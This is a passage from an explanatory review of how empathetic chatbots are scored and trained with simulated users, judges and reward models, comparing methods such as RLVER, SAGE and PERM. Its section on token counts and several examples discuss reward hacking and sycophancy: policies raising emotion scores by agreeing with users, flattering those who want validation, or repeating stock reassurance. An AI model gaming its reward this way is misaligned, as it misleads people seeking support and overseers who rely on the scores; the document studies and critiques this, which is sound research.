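Wang and colleagues took the word "verifiable" from reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. With SAGE, anyone can check that the new score equals the old one plus the stated change. They can also read the reasoning and object if it contradicts the character's profile, which is an advantage over a learned reward model. But the change of −7 is still a language model's judgement, with no known answer to check it against.

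The team also describes the scores as deterministic, in both the original paper and the abstract for the 2026 ICLR conference, which means the same input always gives the same output. This is true of adding each change to the score, the mood ranges and the rules for ending a conversation. But a language model generates the change itself, usually with some randomness, which developers control through a setting called temperature. The paper lists a temperature for the policy but not for the simulated user. Zhang's team ran its questionnaire and dialogue ratings three times and averaged the results, a sensible precaution if a model's ratings vary between runs.

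Setting the temperature to zero would remove most of this variation, which matters in training because GRPO can turn a difference of a point or two into a large advantage. It would not make the scores more accurate.

In *TEA-Bench*, Sui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) base part of the simulated user's reaction on whether the chatbot made up details. Their chatbots can look up maps, weather and news during a support conversation. A separate model checks whether the places, times and events in each reply came from the user or from a lookup, and the simulated user expresses doubt if they didn't. The checker can make mistakes too, but whether a chatbot made up a café has a right answer, unlike how much worse a character should feel.

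### Separating the player from the judge

In SAGE, one model both plays the character and sets the score. *EmoHarbor* (Ye, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among three roles. After each reply, a Thinker updates the user's view of the situation, emotional state and goals, and a Talker writes the user's next message. After the conversation, an Evaluator reads the full record, including the inner states that the chatbot never saw, and rates the support from 1 to 5 on ten scales, such as empathy, problem resolution and mood improvement. GPT-4o takes the first two roles and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B the third, so the model that plays the user doesn't also score the conversation.

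The Thinker can revise the user's goals at every turn, so a character may want comfort first and advice later. SAGE fixes the hidden intention in advance, leaving less room for such a shift. But SAGE produces a score after every reply, so one can see where a conversation went wrong, while EmoHarbor produces ratings only at the end.

EmoHarbor also has a closer link to real people. Ye's team collected the first user profiles through questionnaires, and language models refined and expanded them into a set of 100. The team then recruited 50 people with a problem of their own to discuss. Each participant talked to up to five chatbots without knowing which was which and rated each conversation. This produced 183 usable dialogues, which four language models also rated under three conditions. The table gives the correlations between Qwen3-235B's ratings and the participants' own.

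| What Qwen3-235B could read | Mood improvement | Problem resolution | Empathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Conversation and user profile | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| Conversation, profile and account of the user's inner state | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

The extra information usually helped, but GPT-4's correlation on empathy fell from 0.35 to 0.33. Because the ratings came from the recipients, this is stronger validation than SAGE's. The evidence is still modest, since a correlation of 0.61 accounts for only about 37 per cent of the variation in people's ratings (0.61² ≈ 0.37). It also covers only the Evaluator, because real people held the conversations. To test the simulated conversations, Ye's team asked human judges to compare 50 dialogues, and the judges preferred the full simulator to one with a basic profile 64 per cent of the time.

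### Users who are too easy to help

Developers train language models to be helpful assistants, and the models still behave like assistants when they play someone who needs help. In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) compared real and simulated users in two other tasks, maths tutoring and document writing. They collected 909 conversations between 107 people and nine chatbots, then had GPT-4o play the users. People's messages to the tutor averaged 16 words, while GPT-4o's averaged 90 when its prompt contained only the task and some background.

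When the prompt also described how the person interacted, the average fell to 24 words, and the correlation between the simulation's ratings of the chatbots and the human ratings rose from 0.61 to 0.77. In document writing, a fuller profile raised the correlation from 0.55 to 0.70. These correlations were calculated from 27 group averages, not single conversations. Dou and colleagues also extracted each profile from the person's real conversation, so the simulator had a description of the behaviour it was meant to reproduce. In SAGE, a language model invents the character's manner of speaking instead.

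Real users also differ from one another. In 34 cases, two people worked on the same maths problem with the same chatbot, and their ratings out of ten differed by more than one point in 56 per cent of those cases. A single simulated user per scenario can't reproduce that spread. Simulation remains attractive because it is cheaper. A tutoring conversation cost about 9 cents with a simulated user and $5.33 with a person.

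*Stress-Testing Emotional Support Models* (Heo, Jin and Jo, 2026) also finds that simulated help-seekers are wordy and cooperative, even when the prompt specifies a personality. The paper's simulator draws on Reddit conversations and lets researchers control nine psychological and linguistic features.

Wang and colleagues measured how easily their simulated user is pleased. Its score rose after 52.4 per cent of a set of supportive replies, compared with 33.1 per cent for a stricter version that had firmer orders to keep its hidden intention secret. DeepSeek-R1 rated how openly each version expressed its feelings and needs, giving the standard user 78.6 per cent and the stricter one 63.6 per cent. The standard user could respond well to general encouragement that did not address its goal, so the hidden intention constrains the score less than the design suggests.

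Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Seekers Are Hard to Help*, asked eight experienced counsellors to play difficult clients. Each talked to three of eight Chinese chatbots, rated them and gave a 45-minute interview. The team identified six kinds of difficulty: signs of serious risk, minimal engagement, resistance to help, reluctance to disclose, unstable emotions and rigid negative thinking. The counsellors said the chatbots missed indirect signs of risk, gave advice too early, repeated stock phrases of validation and sometimes took the client's side too strongly.

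The team built a simulated seeker with settings for most of these difficulties but left out signs of serious risk, because language models' safety controls interfere with simulating them. They tested 17 systems on 50 profiles, running each profile once with a plain seeker and once with the difficult one. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the seekers and Qwen3-Max scored the conversations from 1 to 5. With the plain seeker, the strongest models scored close to the maximum on most scales, so their scores hardly distinguished them. With the difficult seeker, nearly every system did much worse. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did best overall, but its score for mood improvement fell by 69 per cent to 1.52 and for engagement by 63 per cent to 1.82.

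In one conversation, the seeker rejected GPT-5.4's opening question and asked for concrete help, and it switched to specific guidance. A specialised support model kept recommending patience and communication after the seeker called such suggestions impractical.

Yang and colleagues also switched on each difficulty separately for SoulChat2.0, a Chinese support model.

| Simulated seeker | Engagement | Mood improvement |
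|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3.66 | 3.24 |
| Discloses little | 3.34 | 2.92 |
| Writes tersely or vaguely | 2.40 | 2.06 |
| Resists help | 2.38 | 1.90 |
| Engages little | 2.04 | 1.92 |
| Emotionally volatile | 1.32 | 1.10 |
| All of these | 1.12 | 1.02 |

Volatility lowers the mood score most, partly by chance. At each turn there is a 30 per cent probability that the simulator must make the seeker more negative than before, whatever the chatbot wrote. The chance of avoiding this over ten turns is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 per cent. Part of the fall in mood therefore comes from the simulator's settings rather than the chatbot's replies. Resistance and low engagement don't depend on this mechanism, and each still cut the mood score by about 40 per cent.

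Difficult seekers may also be useful in training. Yang's team trained a small Qwen model to imitate GPT-5.4's conversations with plain seekers, difficult seekers or both. When tested with the difficult seeker, the model scored 1.28 for adapting its strategy before this training, 2.14 after plain conversations, 2.50 after difficult ones and 2.62 after the mixture. The same simulator supplied the difficult training conversations and the test, so some of the gain may not carry over to other users.

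The counsellors' ratings suggest that the difficult simulator is too harsh. When they played difficult clients, they gave SoulChat2.0 an average of 3.00 for mood improvement, close to its 3.24 with the plain simulator and far above its 1.02 with the difficult one. Across all eight chatbots, the counsellors' average was 2.4, against 1.0 with the difficult simulator. The comparison is rough, because only three counsellors rated each chatbot and Qwen3-Max scored the simulated conversations. The counsellors were also only acting as clients, and Yang and colleagues say that the simulator still needs to be checked against the behaviour of real people seeking support.

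## Training on the simulated user's emotion score

A simulated user that is too easy or too hard to please distorts a benchmark, and if its emotion score is also the training reward, the policy adapts to that flaw. The best-documented attempt to train on such a score is RLVER (reinforcement learning with verifiable emotion rewards), a Tencent project from July 2025. Wang and colleagues published their prompts and settings, compared four versions of the method, and trained models against a deliberately harsher simulated user.

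### How the training ran

The policy started as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open seven-billion-parameter model from Alibaba that could follow instructions but had no special training in emotional support. DeepSeek-V3 played the user in the 500 training scenarios and the 100 test scenarios. The simulated user's final emotion score was the reward for everything the policy wrote in a conversation. Wang and colleagues also mention rewarding each turn with the emotion score at that point, but they describe the experiments as using only the final score.

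Two of the four versions used a "think-then-say" template, in which the policy first wrote its reasoning between two markers, considering the strategy, logic and tone of its reply, and then wrote the reply. A format reward enforced this, so output without the correct markers received zero reward, however well the conversation had gone. The other two versions replied directly. Both templates cast the model as a friend whose goal was to improve the user's mood or bring the two of them closer.

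The direct template also included style advice that the other lacked, which was to keep replies brief and casual and to use everyday words and interjections. Any gap between the versions may therefore come partly from this advice and not only from the lack of reasoning.

Wang and colleagues trained one model with PPO and one with GRPO for each type of template. At each step, PPO ran one conversation per scenario, while GRPO ran four and compared them. They set the policy's temperature to 1 so that the same opening would lead to varied replies. They also added two terms to the training objective, partly to control reply length. One rewards varied output, and the other trains the policy to imitate its own high-reward replies.

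The appendix gives a batch size of 32, and the published learning curves run to at least step 350. If each step used 32 scenarios, the PPO models trained on about 11,000 practice conversations, more than 20 for each of the 500 characters.

### What the scores show

Every version did much better than the untrained model. In the table, "success" means the user's emotion reached 100, and "failure" means it ended below 10. The last column comes from a separate set of everyday conversations, in which the simulated user might want to talk about a hobby or might wait for the chatbot to lead.

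| Model | SAGE score | Success | Failure | Chit-chat score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen2.5-7B | 13.3 | 2% | 76% | 37.8 |
| PPO, direct reply | 61.7 | 24% | 23% | 53.4 |
| PPO, thinking | 79.2 | 42% | 9% | 62.1 |
| GRPO, direct reply | 68.3 | 26% | 10% | 49.2 |
| GRPO, thinking | 72.0 | 34% | 10% | 53.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.4 | 55% | 4% | 83.3 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 79.9 | 51% | 4% | 80.9 |

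The best small model came within about three points of Gemini 2.5 Pro, then the leader on this benchmark. The comparison favours the small model because DeepSeek-V3 supplied its rewards thousands of times in training and then scored its test, while the commercial models had never trained with that simulated user. When Huang and colleagues replaced DeepSeek-V3 with three newer models, RLVER scored between 46.5 and 65.0, still well above its untrained base.

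The chit-chat results also suggest that part of the skill is specific to the training task. OpenAI's o3 scored 62.7 on SAGE and 83.0 on chit-chat, while the PPO model with thinking scored 79.2 and 62.1 and failed in 30 per cent of everyday conversations. Training raised the PPO model's chit-chat score by 24 points, so some of the skill carried over, but the model was still far from a good general conversationalist.

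Other abilities changed little. The PPO model with thinking fell from 77.8 to 76.6 per cent on a 500-problem maths test, a loss of six problems. It rose from 26.7 to 28.0 per cent on a coding benchmark and fell from 70.4 to 68.6 per cent on a test of following precise instructions. GRPO with thinking had the largest fall in maths of the four versions, at 2.6 points. These tests would not show whether a model had become less willing to contradict the user.

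Wang and colleagues had a language model grade the trained chatbots on five skills, each from 1 to 5. PPO with thinking scored higher than GRPO with thinking at recognising deep feelings (3.56 against 3.10) and at identifying the user's core need (3.44 against 3.02). The PPO model that replied directly scored highest at making practical suggestions (3.77). They think reasoning helps a model infer what the user has left unsaid, and that a model without it compensates by offering concrete help.

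### How firm the ranking of versions is

Thinking helped under both algorithms, by 17.5 points with PPO and 3.7 with GRPO. The learning curves show that the PPO run without thinking collapsed during training, which Wang and colleagues call catastrophic, so much of the larger gap may come from one unstable run. They see the collapse as evidence that reasoning stabilises training. This is plausible, but it would take more than one run per version to tell whether the collapse was due to chance.

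The comparison between PPO and GRPO is less reliable because the original paper gives three different scores for GRPO with thinking: 72.0 in the main results, 77.7 in a discussion of conversational style, and 83.8 on the learning curves, where it is higher than PPO's 79.7. In the abstract of the ICLR 2026 version, Wang and colleagues still conclude that GRPO often gives stable gains while PPO can raise certain abilities further.

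The curves use only 30 of the 100 test scenarios, which accounts for some of the variation. With that mix of successes, failures and middling endings, final scores probably have a standard deviation of around 30 points. The standard error of an average over 30 conversations is then

$$\frac{30}{\sqrt{30}} \approx 5.5$$

A difference of five or six points on such a sample could therefore easily be chance. The 11.8-point difference between 72.0 and 83.8 would be large for chance alone, so the figures may also come from different checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different stages of training). Either way, this evidence is too weak to justify choosing PPO over GRPO.

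### Training against a harsher user

Wang and colleagues expected that training with a more demanding simulated user would produce better models, so they trained new PPO models with the stricter version of their user. This version guarded its hidden intention and responded well only to replies that addressed that intention. They then tested all the models with both versions.

| Trained against | Template | Standard test | Harsher test |
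|---|---|---|---|
| Standard user | Thinking | 79.2 | 59.6 |
| Harsher user | Thinking | 66.4 | 44.7 |
| Standard user | Direct reply | 61.7 | 47.7 |
| Harsher user | Direct reply | 19.8 | 25.9 |

Training against the harsher user gave worse results in every comparison, even on the harsher test, which matched the training conditions. Without thinking, the model trained this way barely improved on the untrained model's 13.3.

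Wang and colleagues propose that a reserved user gives a weak model too little to learn from. The untrained model already failed in 76 per cent of conversations with the standard user. If a harsher user ended nearly every conversation early, three replies might earn rewards of 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08. PPO's second network would soon learn to predict about 0.06, so the advantages would be −0.02, 0 and +0.02. One of those replies might have been the start of a good approach, but its advantage would be close to the others. Rescaling the advantages would enlarge the differences, but much of the enlarged difference would be noise.

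The skill grades fit this account. The direct-reply model trained against the harsher user showed little or no improvement in any of the five skills. The thinking model improved at recognising deep feelings and core needs, which a guarded user demands, but became worse at crafting solutions. Wang and colleagues suggest most of its practice conversations never reached the point of giving advice.

The harsher user, however, was both harder to read and harder to please, so the experiment changed the conversations and the reward at once and can't separate their effects. A user who reveals little but responds generously when the chatbot guesses right might have trained the model well. The single runs add uncertainty. The weakest model scored six points higher on the harsher test than on the standard one, which is odd unless chance alone can shift scores by several points or the model had adapted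 to the simulated user it trained with.

Yang and colleagues found that training with difficult simulated seekers did help a small Qwen model, but their model learned by imitating GPT-5.4's replies to those seekers. Imitation supplies good replies from the start, whereas reinforcement learning can only reinforce replies that the policy happens to produce. This suggests that developers who want a chatbot to cope with guarded people could first train it on good conversations with them, then let it practise with simulated ones through reinforcement learning, though none of these experiments tested that sequence.

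### Matching practice to the policy's ability

Another drawback of a fixed level of difficulty is that the policy changes during training. Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Loop Self-Evolution via Verifiable Emotion Feedback for Multi-Turn Empathetic Dialogue*, point out that the same hesitant user may be too difficult for an early policy, instructive for an improving one and redundant for a good one. Their method repeatedly checks which kinds of user the policy can handle and trains it more on those it handles about half the time.

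The team, based mainly at Alibaba, kept each scenario's persona, event and hidden intention and varied the user's behaviour on three scales. The user's disclosure of details could be delayed, conditional or proactive, their negative emotion could be moderate or high, and their trust had four levels, from scepticism to sustained engagement. This gives 24 interaction states, which combine with the eight hidden intentions to make 192 units to track. The policy isn't given the labels and has to infer the user's state from the conversation.

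For each scenario, the program picks a state and runs a group of conversations under identical conditions. In what Wei and colleagues call the inner loop, GRPO trains the policy on the emotion scores from these conversations. In the outer loop, the program counts how many conversations ended at 50 or above. If the four final scores are 35, 45, 62 and 80, the pass rate is 0.5. From its running estimate *p* of the pass rate for a unit, the program calculates a priority:

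$$B = 1 - 2\,|p - 0.5|$$

A unit that the policy passes half the time has a priority of 1. The priority falls to 0.5 at a pass rate of 0.75, and to 0.1 at 0.95 or 0.05. Training therefore shifts away from users whom the policy nearly always satisfies or nearly always fails.

With 192 units and expensive conversations, many estimates rest on one or two groups. Wei and colleagues therefore combine a unit's own record with the record of the same interaction state under the other seven intentions:

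$$p = \frac{S + \lambda q}{N + \lambda}$$

Here *N* is the number of groups so far in this unit, *S* is the sum of their pass rates, *q* is the pass rate for the same state elsewhere, and λ is the weight given to *q*. Suppose a sceptical user who wants praise has come up in two groups and the policy failed every conversation, so *S* is 0 and *N* is 2. If *q* is 0.45 and λ is 2, the estimate is 0.9 / 4 = 0.225, which gives a priority of 0.45. Without *q*, the priority would be zero after only two groups. The program also adds a bonus for units it has rarely tried and reserves a share of practice for uniform sampling, so no kind of user disappears from training.

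The preference for mixed results suits GRPO in particular, because GRPO can turn a small, noisy spread of scores into large advantages. A group with both passes and failures is more likely to contain a real difference between good and bad replies, but it may not, since scores of 49, 49, 51 and 51 also give a pass rate of one half.

### What the dual loop gained

Wei and colleagues compared their method with RLVER-style training that used uniform practice. Both methods started from Qwen3-8B, a newer model than the one in the Tencent work, and used the same number of practice conversations. The team ran each method three times, which is rare in this field.

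| Training | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean SAGE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform practice | 70.03 | 72.23 | 73.76 | 72.01 |
| Dual loop | 81.02 | 78.58 | 78.11 | 79.24 |

The weakest dual-loop run beat the strongest uniform run by more than four points. The means differ by 7.23, about five times the standard error of the difference, so chance variation in training is unlikely to explain the gap. The share of conversations that reached the top score rose from 43 to 49 per cent, and the share that failed fell from 15.3 to 11.3 per cent.

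Making the users more varied by adding the 24 states and sampling them evenly didn't help. The score was 69.42, slightly below training without them, which agrees with the Tencent finding that training with harder users doesn't automatically improve learning. An existing method that favours groups whose rewards vary most scored 68.51. It has no fixed standard of success, so noise in the simulated user can look like a useful learning opportunity.

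The ablations, which each removed one component, are less certain because each was run only once. Removing the bonus for rarely tried units lowered the score by 4.19 points, and removing the borrowed evidence lowered it by 3.04. Removing the uniform share lowered it by only 1.08, which is less than the 2.9-point spread among the three full runs. Changing the pass mark from 50 to 40 or 60 changed the score by no more than a point.

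Wei and colleagues also checked that the simulated users behaved as instructed. Another model, Qwen3-Max, read 120 conversations without the labels and correctly identified all three settings in 68.3 per cent of them, compared with about 4 per cent expected from guessing. The user kept the original persona, event and hidden need in 92.5 per cent of the conversations. In the other 7.5 per cent, users who seemed harder may have seemed so partly because one of these had changed.

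One published conversation illustrates the kind of error that the method may reduce. The simulated user is a 23-year-old illustrator whose partner dismisses her art. Her hidden need is to be recognised as an artist and helped to reflect on what she expects from the relationship. The uniformly trained model endorsed her hostility towards her partner, and her emotion score fell from 40 to 10. The dual-loop model talked about the labour and identity in her work, and her score rose to 98. Wei and colleagues chose the example, so it doesn't show how often this happens, only that the score can fall when a model agrees with the user but misses her need.

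The gain outside SAGE was small. On ESC-Eval, a benchmark of supportive dialogue with different simulated users and a different judge, the average rose from 2.49 to 2.55 out of 4. Human raters also preferred the dual-loop model. The controller uses the emotion score to steer practice, so one would expect the largest improvement on a benchmark that uses that score.

### Choices for a developer

The model that simulates the user affects both how high the scores are and which replies earn them. A generous simulator such as GPT-4o does limited harm when used for ranking, but it is riskier in training because a policy could learn to offer more of the surface reassurance that GPT-4o rewarded in Zhang and colleagues' tests. DeepSeek-V3 is safer for training than GPT-4o because it gave lower scores to generic comfort that didn't address the causes of the problem.

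The right difficulty for the simulated user depends on what the policy can already do. A developer can check this with little compute by running the untrained model through a few hundred scenarios and looking at the spread of final scores. Wang and colleagues' standard user gave enough signal for learning even though the untrained model failed three conversations in four. Their harsher user nearly stopped the direct-reply model from learning. If almost every conversation ends near zero, the developer should soften the user, start with a stronger model or provide examples to imitate before reinforcement learning. The spread is useful only if it reflects the quality of the replies, so someone should also read some of the highest- and lowest-scoring conversations.

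Much of a method's apparent success comes from the starting model. Qwen2.5-7B gained 66 points and Qwen3-8B gained 25 with the dual loop, yet both ended at 79.2. The equal scores are a coincidence, because the two projects used different starting models, algorithms and training settings. The larger gain mainly reflects the older model's lower starting score. Wang and colleagues also found that starting from a checkpoint with some ordinary conversational training gave better results and faster learning, even though that training contained little about emotions. A stronger starting model produces some good replies from the start, and reinforcement learning needs good replies to reinforce.

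The turn limit affects which style of support is rewarded. Characters start at 40 and gain at most 10 points per reply, so the best possible score with a limit of five turns is 90. Suppose a guarded user's score stays at 40 for four turns while the chatbot earns some trust. With a limit of eight turns, four perfect replies could then raise the score only to 80, but with ten turns it could still reach 100. A short limit thus favours lifting the user's mood quickly over exploring the problem slowly, and a policy trained under it may hurry people who need time.

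Longer conversations require more model calls. With 500 scenarios, four conversations per scenario and eight turns per conversation, the simulated user reacts and then replies 16,000 times, which takes 32,000 calls to a large model for one pass through the training set. Ten turns raise this to 40,000. Longer conversations also make it harder to tell which reply led to the final score.

### Do token counts rule out reward hacking?

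Wang and colleagues argue that their models learned empathy and didn't merely find a trick, citing the number of tokens the models generated during training. PPO with thinking was at first more concise than PPO without it, and its output grew only after its emotion score was high. GRPO with thinking used fewer tokens than GRPO without it for most of training. They conclude that the gains did not come from writing longer replies, and describe the method as resistant to reward hacking.

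The narrow conclusion is reasonable. Counts of generated tokens normally include private reasoning, and if these do, the replies the user saw were even shorter than the curves suggest. SAGE doesn't seem to favour length in general. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o had the highest score, 79.9, with about 3,300 tokens per conversation, while o3 used 13,300 and scored 62.7.

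The broader conclusion doesn't follow, because Wang and colleagues had already included a term in the training objective to control verbosity. The token counts therefore can't show whether the emotion reward alone would have encouraged longer replies. A policy was also unlikely to exploit the reward through length. When the simulated user hopes to hear that they did nothing wrong, the policy can raise its score by simply agreeing, which takes one short sentence. The team observed that the direct-reply models settled on phrases such as "You're not alone", a habit that a token count would miss or even count in the models' favor because such phrases are short.

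The variety of simulated users is a better defence against gaming the emotion score, because their hidden intentions differ and a single trick works less well across all of them. But the policy can still learn to recognise the users who want flattery and flatter them.

In *Can You Break RLVER?*, Deeraj S K, Devarajan and colleagues (2026) ran 480 conversations with hostile simulated users who manipulated, escalated or demanded unconditional validation. On a scale from 0 to 1, the PPO model with thinking had an average final emotion score of 0.963, against 0.761 for an untrained model of the same size. But the difference was not significant (p = 0.65) on a separate measure of how well the models kept track of the user's emotional state. Deeraj S K and colleagues limit their finding to what is visible in this family of simulators, and a model might follow a user's feelings without showing it.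 Still, the result gives reason to doubt that a higher emotion score by itself demonstrates deeper understanding.

A more direct test of reward hacking would score the policy with judges that were not used in its training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) does this for models trained on written criteria, using a panel of three judges from different model families. For an emotion reward, the test would compare the training score with the panel's score at regular intervals. If both rise together, the policy is probably improving in a way that other judges recognise. If the emotion score keeps rising after the panel's score levels off or falls, the policy has started to exploit its simulated user, even if its replies are short.

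## Scoring replies with rubrics, judges and learned reward models

A simulated user needs a character, a hidden intention and several turns of conversation before its emotion score becomes informative. Many developers instead have a model score each reply as soon as the policy writes it. For the student who failed her exam, the policy might write eight candidate replies to one message, and GRPO could compare their scores. This takes less computation than simulating whole conversations, and the developer can write down what a good reply should do. But these scores don't take into account how the person responds.

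### One rubric for every reply

In *Kardia-R1*, Yuan, Cui and colleagues (2025) used a judge with a fixed rubric. They collected 671 public profiles from PersonalityCafe, an online community where people describe their personalities. GPT-4o wrote 22,080 conversations between people with these profiles and a supporter, and revised weak supporter replies up to five times. They first trained the policy to imitate the conversations that had gone smoothly, then trained it with GRPO on the harder ones.

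Each output contains an account of the user's situation, some reasoning, an emotion label and the reply. The reward is the average of three scores, each at most 1, for the correct format, an emotion label that matches the dataset's, and the judge's assessment of relevance, fluency, empathy, fit with the persona and safety. The label scores either 1 or 0. A correctly formatted output with the right label and the worst possible reply therefore gets a reward of (1 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 0.67, the same as one with the wrong label and a perfect reply. As a result, training almost always favours outputs with the right label, however good or bad the replies are.

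The table gives the results for the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Apart from label accuracy, the scores run up to 5.

| Training | Correct emotion label | Empathy | Fit with persona | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 2.59 | 3.75 | 4.49 |
| Imitation only | 66.4% | 3.74 | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| Learned reward model | 44.9% | 3.10 | 4.12 | 4.51 |
| Full method with rubric judge | 66.5% | 3.79 | 4.64 | 4.66 |

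Imitation produced nearly all the improvement in empathy. The rubric judge added 0.05 to empathy and 0.25 to fit with the persona. GPT-5-mini scored the test on the same five criteria that the judge used in training, which favours the rubric method over the alternatives. Yuan and colleagues conclude that readable criteria work better than a learned reward model, but they tested only one.

Some of the comparisons with larger models also look unreliable. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 1.18 for empathy, less than half the score of the seven-billion-parameter version. The gap probably comes from a problem with the prompt or output format.

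### Scores from several viewpoints

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PERM*, based their reward on the empathy cycle, a theory that Godfrey Barrett-Lennard published in 1981. In this theory, a supporter grasps what someone feels and expresses that understanding, and the person then perceives it. The policy writes a private analysis of the situation before its reply, and GPT-4o-mini gives four scores, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

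- *Resonation* is how well the analysis identifies the person's feeling, its cause and the need behind it.
- *Expression* is how naturally and warmly the reply conveys that understanding.
- *Reception* is how supported the person would probably feel.
- The *bystander* score is how clear, accurate and free of repetition and flattery the reply is.

The reward is the harmonic mean of the first three scores, minus a penalty that depends on the bystander score *b*:

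$$r = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{r_{\text{res}}} + \frac{1}{r_{\text{exp}}} + \frac{1}{r_{\text{rec}}}} - 0.5\,(1 - b)$$

The harmonic mean stays low if any one score is low. Suppose a policy analyses the student's dread perfectly and writes a warm reply, but the judge predicts that the reply would have little emotional effect on her. Scores of 1, 1 and 0.25 have an ordinary average of 0.75 but a harmonic mean of 3 / (1 + 1 + 4) = 0.5. If the reply is also repetitive and has a bystander score of 0.5, the penalty is 0.25 and the reward falls to 0.25.

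The team trained Qwen2.5-7B on 3,000 single exchanges. On EQ-Bench 3, a test of emotional intelligence that a language model marks out of 100, its score rose from 60.1 to 66.6. Training with a general-purpose reward model gave 62.3, and the published RLVER model scored 61.8.

Removing the resonation score lowered the overall score by 4.3 points, the largest drop from removing any one score, although the user never sees the analysis being scored. Removing the expression score lowered it by only 0.4, which may be chance. Without the bystander score, warmth rose from 12.7 to 13.1 out of 20, but practical emotional skill fell from 13.4 to 12.5 and the overall score fell to 64.9. This suggests that rewarding empathy alone makes a policy warmer but less useful, and that an explicit criterion can partly correct this.

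Training on single exchanges also limits what the policy can learn. When Huang and colleagues tested this reward on SAGE, the trained model scored only 9.6, against 9.1 for the untrained one, although the trained model also did better on EQ-Bench 3. Rewarding good first replies may do little to help the model in conversations where it has to find out what the person wants.

### Grading the reasoning and penalising repetition

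PEER, the system by Wang, Liu and colleagues, also rewards the reasoning before a reply, but marks each step right or wrong. The policy first summarises the problem and the stage of support, then infers the person's emotion (sometimes from a photograph of their face), and then picks a strategy. Twenty annotators labelled these three steps in 5,467 dialogues and compared the original reply with a generated one.

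Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.69 for the steps and 0.56 for the replies. The score for replies overstates agreement because the team had dropped the replies on which no two annotators agreed.

The team trained a single reward model on these labels. It grades the reasoning steps in order and then the reply, so its grade for the reply can take the reasoning into account. Separate models for the reasoning and the reply might approve an analysis that calls for comfort alongside a reply full of practical advice. Each correct step earns 0.5 points, a reply at least as good as the reference earns 0.5, and a complete format earns 1.

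The reply therefore accounts for at most 0.5 of 3 points, although it is the only part the user reads. An output with two correct steps and a losing reply earns 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 points, the same as an output with one correct step and a winning reply.

The reward model also makes many mistakes. Its verdicts on replies, chosen from four options, matched the annotators' in 62 per cent of test cases, compared with 52 per cent for GPT-4o. It detected 67 per cent of faulty summaries but only 30 per cent of misread emotions and 43 per cent of unsuitable strategies. A policy that misreads a feeling would therefore usually still get the half point.

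Training made the replies more repetitive, so the team divided each reward *r* by two terms that grow with similarity:

$$\tilde{r} = \frac{r}{(1 + \tau s_{\text{history}})(1 + \tau s_{\text{group}})}$$

The two *s* values are the reply's average similarity to earlier messages and to the other candidates. The factor τ is close to 1 for ordinary replies and falls towards 0 for very short ones, so "hello" is barely penalized. Suppose a stock reply earns 2.5 points and has similarities of 0.3 and 0.6, while a more specific one earns 2.0 and has similarities of 0.1 and 0.2. With τ at 1, the stock reply scores 2.5 / (1.3 × 1.6) = 1.20, and the specific one scores 2.0 / (1.1 × 1.2) = 1.52. The penalty may also discourage restating the user's own words, which is a legitimate support strategy.

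The table shows the effect of each stage. The SAGE scores are averaged over two simulated users, and the last two columns give ESC-Eval scores, here out of 100.

| Training | SAGE score | SAGE failures | Diversity | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5 | 16.5% | 77.4 | 98.8 |
| Imitation | 26.0 | 47.5% | 62.6 | 87.5 |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | 73.5 | 13.5% | 67.9 | 96.3 |
| With the repetition penalty | 85.1 | 4.5% | 78.5 | 91.6 |

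After reinforcement learning, the model scored 47.5 points higher than with imitation alone but only one point higher than the untrained model, because imitation had first lowered the score so much. Most of the improvement over the untrained model came with the repetition penalty, which also restored diversity. The safety score fell by nearly five points at that stage, so a developer who copied the penalty should check safety separately.

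### A learned reward model with examples to consult

*ESCRAG-R1* uses a learned reward model and gives the policy examples of good replies. It simulated conversations based on ESConv and generated pairs of replies from stronger and weaker lines of reasoning. GPT-5-chat scored each reply from the viewpoints of the client, a counsellor and an outside judge. The training data included only pairs in which one reply scored at least as high as the other on every measure and higher on three or more, which left 3,667 pairs.

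The reward model turns a conversation and a reply into one number. For each pair, training reduces the quantity

$$-\log \sigma(r^{+} - r^{-})$$

where *r*⁺ and *r*⁻ are the scores of the better and worse replies and σ converts their difference into a probability between 0 and 1. If the better reply scores 1.2 and the worse one 0.4, the probability is 0.69 and the loss is 0.37. If the scores were the other way round, the loss would be 1.17, and training would correct the model more strongly. The strict filter makes the labels cleaner, but it removes close calls, and a policy's candidate replies to the same message often differ only slightly.

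During training and use, the policy drafts a reply, retrieves the three most relevant examples from the collection of preferred replies, and writes a new version. Imitation again brought most of the gain, with 500 examples from GPT-4o raising a three-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 7.12 to 8.14 on a ten-point scale. GRPO raised the score to 8.35, retrieval at test time raised it to 8.44, and using retrieval in training as well raised it to 8.50.

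The seven-billion-parameter version scored 8.63, just ahead of GPT-4o with retrieval at 8.59. GPT-5-chat scored this test, and it had also chosen the training preferences and the examples available to the policy. Human annotators gave some independent support, preferring the trained model to GPT-4o with retrieval in 57 of 100 contexts.

One published case suggests that this reward may teach a chatbot to offer reassurance in place of advice. A client whose friends make hurtful jokes asks whether to keep seeing them. A version trained without retrieval acknowledges the hurt and raises the idea of setting boundaries. The full system drops the boundaries, offers more reassurance and asks whether the client would like to talk more. One of the examples it retrieved describes a counsellor who avoids direct advice. The paper presents the full system's reply as an improvement, but that reply does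 not answer the client's question.

### A new rubric at every turn

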